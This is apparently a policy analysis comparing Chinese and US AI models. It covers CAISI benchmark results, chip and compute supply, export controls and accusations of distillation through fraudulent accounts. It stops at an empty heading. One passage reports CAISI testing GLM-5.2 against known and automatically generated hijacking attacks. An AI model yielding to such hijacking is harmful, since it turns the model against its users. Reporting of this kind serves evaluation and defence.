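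DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they used different tests. Both measured V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. V4 Pro fell well behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report.

The software results are weak evidence for one possible explanation, that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests. If it had, V4 Pro should do worse on a secret test than a US model with the same public score, but it did not. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on the secret PortBench, while V4 Pro scored 74% and 44%. Claude Opus 4.8, which CAISI tested later, also dropped from 87% to 61%. PortBench seems to be a harder test on which the best models can still outscore the others.

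The running conditions also mattered. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6. Compared with DeepSeek's table, the Chinese model lost almost seven points and the American one lost two. DeepSeek had used its own software to run the model as an agent and allowed up to 500 steps, with as many as 512,000 tokens in view at a time. CAISI used a standard agent program and a budget of 500,000 "weighted tokens" per task, which it calculates as follows:

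weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The total input counts everything in the model's context again at each step. A run of 500 steps with an average of 100,000 tokens in context would total 50 million input tokens. Two per cent of that is 1 million, so the input alone would be twice the budget. DeepSeek's conditions therefore allowed long runs that CAISI's would have cut short. If V4 Pro needed such runs more often than Opus 4.6, the budget explains part of the difference. An equal budget is still a reasonable basis for comparison, since a model that needs more steps also costs more to run.

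### How far to trust the eight months

The Decoder's news report on the evaluation, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI does have a stake in the result. The White House's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST calls CAISI a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said it was clear that "American AI dominates".

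CAISI has kept the PortBench tasks secret, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking for errors or for tasks that happen to suit US models. V4 Pro's 32% in cyber security is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and inferred the results for the rest.

CAISI's weighting also widens the gap. It weights the five domains equally, so the one cyber security test and the one abstract reasoning test each count for as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro did badly on both, and it trails GPT-5.5 by 20 percentage points under this weighting, compared with 14 in a plain average of the nine scores. CAISI's choice has a good reason behind it, since a plain average would give a third of the weight to mathematics tests that no longer separate the models.

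These averages concern the capability gap. The effect on the lag could be quite different, because it depends on how well older US models did. If US models had only recently become good at a certain kind of puzzle, a Chinese model could score 30 points lower than the newest US model and still be only a few months behind.

In response to the charge of picking favourable tests, CAISI says it committed to its overall benchmark suite in advance. That rules out choosing tests after seeing V4 Pro's results, but the suite could still have favoured US models from the start, because CAISI had known since 2025 that DeepSeek was weakest in software and cyber security. However, CAISI also published findings that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on most of the benchmarks CAISI compared.

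The best support for CAISI's eight-month estimate comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government and had no stake in the result. Its index uses different tests and a different formula, but it also places the V4 Pro preview close to GPT-5, with scores of 149.2 and 150. DeepSeek's table contains only tests that DeepSeek chose, so eight months is the better estimate for the preview. That estimate does not apply to the stronger formal version from August.

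The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has stayed about the same. Both can be true, because CAISI's scale measures odds, and a constant gap in percentage points becomes a growing gap in odds as models from both countries approach full marks on a test. For example, a ten-point gap means the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 when the scores are 50% and 40%, but by a factor of 3.4 when they are 95% and 85%.

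### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment a month later. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months.

CAISI's tests are not good evidence that China has gained two months since April. CAISI matched V4 Pro to a US model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) shows that the two Chinese models' scores differ by no more than 2.1 points on each of the seven science, software and mathematics tests given to both. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only in cyber security. The test suite also changed between the two assessments. The table of results for GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning test, and CAISI had added a new cyber test and refitted the whole scale. Some of the apparent catching up probably comes from these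 changes, and some from the looseness of the word "similar". A lag of six to eight months describes both models better than either figure alone.

Z.ai's own claims were again more favourable than CAISI's results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but in CAISI's tests it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without it, the model's scores were 5–10% lower.

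GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. None of the 31 publicly known attacks CAISI tried ever succeeded against it. CAISI then used software that kept inventing new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood these longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

CAISI's later assessments, of Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September, covered only cyber security, so its general results predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model came within three points of the best US model on the Artificial Analysis index in October (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was only about five months behind at its release. A general CAISI test of either Kimi model might well show a lag of less than six months.

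### Models that companies have not released

CAISI and the public leaderboards both count from release dates, although companies have usually had their models for some time by then. Suppose that the public lag is L months, that US companies use a new model internally for a months before they release it, and that Chinese companies do so for b months. The lag between the models inside the companies is then:

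internal lag = L + a − b

In a hypothetical case where the public lag is eight months, and US companies delay release by five months and Chinese companies by two, the internal lag would be 11 months. If both sides delay equally, the internal lag equals the public lag. There are no reliable public figures for either side's delay. The delays also vary from model to model, because companies hold some models back for safety reasons or for lack of chips and rush others out to answer a competitor.

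Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much a withheld model can add to the US lead. In April 2026, Anthropic judged it too useful to attackers for general release and gave it only to selected defenders of important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI tested it and included the scores in its report on GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public also in April, was about level with Mythos Preview on PortBench (78% against 80%) and slightly better at hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview was well ahead at repairing software (90% against 81%) and at building working attacks from known flaws (57% against 41%). In that month, the withheld model added little to the US lead for general purposes but a lot in some skills that matter to a security service.

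Chinese companies also hold models back. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August before it published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During such a delay, outsiders cannot get the weights, but the company and anyone it shares them with can already use the model.

In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US lead at roughly seven months. He thinks the actual gap may be widening because US companies use their AI models to speed up work on the next ones. If so, the advantage would appear inside the companies before it appeared in public tests. But The Decoder notes that Chinese developers also say their models speed up their research, so McGuire's argument holds only if US companies gain more from this than Chinese ones do. That is plausible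 if better models and more chips bring larger gains, but release dates cannot confirm it.

The US government has more access to American companies' models than to Chinese ones. For its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that are not available to the public and have some safeguards switched off. For the Chinese models, it relied on published weights and did not use the developers' online services. It had less access to Kimi K3, which it assessed with Britain's AI Security Institute days before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted. To test Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max on PortBench, CAISI would have to send its secret tasks to Alibaba's servers.

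## What counts of chips and computing power show

The US lead over China is much larger in computing power than in test performance. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six to eight months on the broader tests. Either compute matters less than US policy assumes, or Chinese developers have found ways around the shortage, some of which may not last.

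### How analysts count compute

Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion low-precision calculations a second, so a chip with half that speed counts as 0.5. The unit does not account for memory, networking and software, which can make a large difference in practice.

Nobody publishes a full list of who has which chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines company accounts, disclosures and press reports into a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The national shares come mainly from customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that these records are useful because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. 何 also reports that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and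 that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

The company figures rest on different evidence again, mostly what developers have disclosed about their electricity use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

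| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The explorer covers no Chinese developers, but another Epoch estimate gives a rough figure for China as a whole. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone used. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put the total between 1.6 and 2.9 million.

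Epoch AI has also published a lower estimate, in which Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest US cloud companies owned. That estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, so it probably misses most smuggled chips. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

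National totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power any one laboratory has. The five US developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of the world total, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories. The gap in computing power between a Chinese laboratory and its US rivals could be much smaller than sevenfold if China concentrated its chips in a few companies, or much larger if it spread them thinly.

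Individual data centres are easier to check because they are visible from space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 kilowatts for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. China can build power stations quickly, but it needs about twice as much generating capacity for the same amount of compute.

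### Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei designs most of the AI chips made in China. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the share would be 6%. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's production, which would put the country's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

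One limit is fabrication. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, while Nvidia uses Taiwan's TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Epoch does not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030.

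Huawei can partly make up for this by using more silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good pieces is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 mm² work. At the same defect rate, 35% of 400 mm² pieces would work, and 18% of 665 mm² pieces. Huawei's 2025 AI chip contained two pieces of about 665 mm² each, and its 2026 chip contains two of about 400 mm² each. Switching to smaller pieces probably doubled the share that work, but it left less room on each chip for computing.

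The tighter limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An AI processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, and HBM supplies the data quickly by stacking memory chips next to the processor. Only three companies outside China make it in large quantities. In late 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026, and its breakdown of Huawei's production for the year shows how much depends on it:

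| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the units use foreign memory. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. That would be barely more than Huawei's total two years earlier. Huawei could exceed this by continuing to build chips with slower memory, but its published plans do not include any.

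Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, and by 2028 fabrication will probably hold Huawei back more than it does now. Epoch splits the production gap into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the compute that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
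| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

These figures count only Chinese HBM, so the 2026 gap is much larger than the one for Huawei's total output. Smuggling would make little difference in 2028. Epoch calculates that even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it made, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

China compares better when chips are used to answer users, because running a model often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed. Epoch thinks Huawei's 950DT may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also connects more chips into one system, and plans to join 8,192 this year, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. How well such a large system works depends on the software, and Huawei has not published the network figures outsiders would need to judge it.

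Software has been a serious weakness so far. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis adds that Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next-generation model and that the company still served most of its output from Western hardware. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If so, Chinese hardware can already handle a large training run, although it may take longer and cost more than on Nvidia's chips.

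### Permitted Nvidia sales

The US loosened its policy on selling chips directly to China in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case. It had previously presumed it would refuse them, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes. The conditions in the Federal Register include checks on who uses the chips and a cap on sales to China at 50% of the volume the maker ships to US customers.

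Sales on that scale could matter more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, so three million would also exceed the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025.

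Far fewer have arrived. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November. Beijing had let some through, and several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each, but it had not approved large-scale imports. The chips in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of Huawei's production for the year. Letting them in would ease China's shortage considerably, so part of the shortage is now the government's own choice, most likely to protect demand for Chinese chips.

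### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling draw on court cases, journalism and trade statistics. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is higher than those of other research groups, but each group's estimate lies within the others' margins of error.

Trade records give an independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold difference in servers is harder to explain that way.

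If smuggled chips really make up a third of China's compute, better enforcement would hurt China, but only gradually, because the chips already there will keep working for years.

### Rented chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use US chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. US rules generally allowed this until November 19, 2026, when a BIS rule against it took effect. The scale of this renting is unclear, but it was important enough for BIS to act. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

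The rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading a job across them.

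Chips that already serve Chinese customers are harder to control. Data centres that provide these services have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the details. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

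The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of what overseas chips are worth. According to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If development slows in proportion to the loss of chips, about half of Moonshot's development compute must be abroad. This estimate is rough because the sources are anonymous and the forecast covers the worst case.

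If the interval between Moonshot's releases doubled but each new model still arrived as close to the US frontier as before, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and the average lag would grow by about three months. If each release instead brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps between releases, unless they had lost their overseas chips too.

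Customers and suppliers have begun to react. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November.

### How compute becomes capability

A developer with more chips can train a larger model on more data, or give a model more attempts at each task during reinforcement learning. But each further step in ability tends to require a multiple of the compute used for the previous step, which is why developers talk about tenfold increases in compute.

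Most research compute goes to experiments rather than the final training run, as Epoch found for OpenAI in 2024. Researchers test new designs and training methods on smaller models, and most ideas fail. A laboratory with ten times the chips can try ten times as many ideas, or test the same ideas on larger models, where the results are more reliable.

A country with more chips can also get better results from the same finished model, because the model can reason for longer and make repeated attempts. This applies to armed forces as much as to companies.

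AI companies also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Suppose a US company has 700 units of compute and uses half to serve customers, while a Chinese company has 100 units and needs 70 for its smaller customer base. The US company has seven times as much compute in total but almost twelve times as much for research (350 units against 30). Gaining customers leaves a company with less compute for research in the short run, although the revenue can pay for more chips if it is able to buy them. A company can partly avoid this problem by publishing its model's weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

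Chinese developers describe the shortage in similar terms. MiniMax's founder Yan Junjie, for example, called compute his company's biggest constraint. Founders may prefer to blame a lack of chips rather than their own models, but Yan's complaint fits the delays at other companies.

### What a sevenfold deficit should mean in months

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. A follower with fewer chips can therefore match an old US model once methods have improved enough. If the follower has 1/D of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the lag in years is:

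L = ln(D) / ln(g)

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a tenfold compute deficit means a lag of ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1 years, and a lag of seven months implies a deficit of only 3^(7/12), or 1.9 times.

The lag depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. The estimate that it halves every eight months has a range of five to 14 months, so a tenfold compute deficit could mean a lag of anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. The estimate also predates reasoning models, and the rate may have changed since. But for a tenfold deficit to produce a seven-month lag, the compute needed would have to fall about 52-fold every year.

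Much of the mismatch comes from an assumption in the formula. It treats the leader's compute as constant, when in fact US companies had far less of it a year ago. A Chinese developer that wants to match last year's US model has to match last year's US compute, not today's. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of k each year, the formula becomes:

L = ln(D) / ln(g × k)

Epoch's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The table shows what these rates imply if g is 3:

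| Growth of the leader's compute | Lag from a tenfold deficit | Lag from a 7.2-fold deficit | Deficit implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 22 months | 1.9 times |
| 2.5-fold a year | 14 months | 12 months | 3.2 times |
| Fourfold a year | 11 months | 10 months | 4.3 times |

If computing power grows at OpenAI's rate, China's 7.2-fold national deficit implies a lag of about ten months, close to CAISI's estimate of eight. Compute therefore explains the US lead better than the simple calculation suggests, though the two estimates still differ by about two months.

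Several things could account for the rest. Chinese companies rent chips abroad that the national count leaves out, and the best laboratories may get more than their share of the chips at home. A follower also needs fewer experiments, because it can read published research and see from the leader's products which goals are achievable. If most research compute goes to ideas that fail, avoiding half of those failures would save a large share of it. Distillation also replaces some of the compute a developer would otherwise need. Public tests may also make the lag look shorter than it is.

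Because the lag in the formula depends on the logarithm of the compute deficit, even a large cut in China's relative compute would add only a few months to the US lead. If stricter controls raised the deficit from 7.2 to 20 times, a cut of almost two thirds in China's relative compute, the implied lag at OpenAI's growth rate would rise from about ten months to 14 or 15. The increase would be smaller if Chinese developers found new ways to compensate. Slower growth in the United States would also lengthen the lag in months, but only because the frontier itself would be moving more slowly.

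### Two readings of export controls

Supporters of export controls think the controls work, but with a delay. Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips and memory stacks before each new rule took effect. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, despite the controls. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the 910C, used TSMC processors and Korean memory. On this view, the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of the controls' effect, because developers were still using old stock and rented chips, both of which are now running out.

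Critics think the controls push China to do without US technology. SemiAnalysis notes that Chinese developers have adapted by processing many users' requests in one batch and by splitting the stages of answering a request between different machines. According to Epoch, the shortage could also help Huawei, because Chinese laboratories that have to use its chips find faults in its software, which Huawei then fixes for later users. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way.

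DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish many of their methods, which weakens the argument from efficiency, because a US company with seven times the compute can use them too. A better method that everyone adopts raises g for both countries and shortens the lag somewhat, but it cannot put China ahead. The argument about chips is stronger, because Huawei's experience with Chinese customers stays with Huawei. But Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and HBM and lithography limit how many chips Huawei can make, however good its software becomes.

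Both views could also be right, since controls could set China back several months in the late 2020s and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Supporters of the controls have the better case up to about 2030, because most of the evidence for a delay concerns quantities that analysts can at least estimate, such as memory stacks and production lines, while the evidence for a lasting Chinese alternative consists mainly of plans and first attempts.

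### Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

The next year or so will test several dated forecasts:

| Forecast | Due |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's trend reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview (scaling01) | Late December 2026 |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 (source quoted by The Business Times) | First quarter of 2027 or later |
| The trend for all Chinese models reaches the level of Mythos Preview (scaling01) | March 2027 |
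| Huawei's Horinger site grows to 141,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | First quarter of 2028 |
| Huawei's output is about 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory (Epoch AI) | 2028 |

The forecasts for Chinese models extend trends from before the remote-access rule. If Chinese releases come later than forecast through 2027 and the lag grows, that would support the view that controls work with a delay. If the lag stays at six to eight months while Chinese companies train more of their models on Huawei chips, that would support the critics. GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November, is an imperfect test because one source blamed its delay partly on US companies' defences against distillation.

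Earlier predictions have both overestimated and underestimated the US lead. In 2022, some experts put it at three years, which would have meant that no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until March 2026. One did so almost two years earlier. People who expected China to catch up soon after DeepSeek's R1 were also wrong, at least on Epoch's index.

Hardware forecasts have done better, perhaps because factories take years to build, though it is harder to predict what either government will allow. CFR argued that Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it raised production a hundredfold, and Huawei's share in 2026 is still under 4%. Epoch AI predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and they still do. But the large H200 sales that CFR warned about have not happened, mainly because Beijing held them back.

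The hardware forecasts become much less certain after 2030. Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which would let it fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. It has started with phone chips and intends to use the method in an AI chip in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made with a more advanced manufacturing process. Epoch estimates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its output in 2026. Nvidia would make about 100 million in 2028.

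## What investigations of copying and restricted access show

China's shortage of computing power implies a lag of 10 to 12 months, but the broader tests show a lag of six to eight months. US officials say copying explains much of the difference. They have good evidence that Chinese companies used false accounts to query US models on a large scale, but very little evidence of how many months this saved.

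### How distillation works

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a distiller can use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write worked solutions for the weaker one to imitate. It can spell out its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, which many US companies now hide to prevent copying. It can filter errors out of training data, and it can grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. This grading matters most on hard tasks, where simple software can't check the result. Only a capable model can judge, for example, whether a program rewritten in another language still does everything the original did.

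Distillation is often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers its customers distillation tools. The dispute is about developers who use false accounts or resellers to get around a company's terms and its ban on Chinese customers.

Stealing a model's weights would be far more serious than distilling it, because the thief would get the whole model at once, including abilities that the developer blocks in its public products. Distillation can copy only what appears in the model's answers, and the copier still needs a decent model of its own and the chips to train it. But even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't prevent distillation, which doesn't require access to them.

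Published research passes on methods but not trained abilities. For example, Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's technique for processing long texts with less computation, according to *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University. New staff bring knowledge of what worked and what failed at their previous employers, which is usually legal unless they also bring those employers' files. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China's motive for stealing AI had been limited until recently but was growing, because the best models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cyber security. He added that many US developers are young companies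 with little experience of serious espionage.

### What the US companies found

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table divides his estimate in proportion to the number of exchanges.

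| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, computer use, vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agent coding, tool use | 120–325 billion |

CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and concludes that the copied data would be larger "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal third would be about eight to 21 times as large, but the shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's comes to less than 6.4 billion tokens. The figures are therefore strong evidence that copying was important to MiniMax, but much weaker evidence that it was important to DeepSeek, the company most often accused of it. However, they cover only what Anthropic detected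 on its own models, and DeepSeek may have taken more from others.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while MiniMax was still training a model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

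Anthropic published its totals and described its methods but did not release the logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. It also competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argues that copying explains progress that others take as proof that the controls have failed. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, though Google did not name those responsible.

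### What the US government has alleged

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop the model. He wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation (Quartz, 2026). He did not publish the information he cited.

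The release dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it for everyone on June 12 because of a US government order, and restored it around the start of July. The public had had less than three weeks of access in all when Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16. Training a model that large normally takes months, so answers from Fable 5 could probably have influenced only the final stages. Those stages can add a lot of ability, but most of Kimi K3 must have come from other sources, possibly including older US models.

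In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data.

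The agencies named dozens of US models that they said the companies had copied, but they published no traffic data, and parts of the list are inconsistent. They said DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for others to use. The main accusation may still be true, but these errors are a reason not to rely on the details. "Billions of tokens" is also a smaller amount than it sounds, since Artificial Analysis used 13.9 billion tokens just to test MiniMax M4.

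On November 20 two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The heading of Finding 3 in the House Homeland Security Committee document says that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The committees got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, but these companies use Chinese models, so their evidence is more about adoption than about copying. On copying, the chairmen's foreword cites federal investigations, and the committees also drew on the September advisory, classified briefings and talks with AI developers. Finding 3 therefore adds little independent evidence that the public can check.

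Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found more than 80 public Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. These documents show that the practice exists, but not how the six companies built their flagship models.

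### The replies

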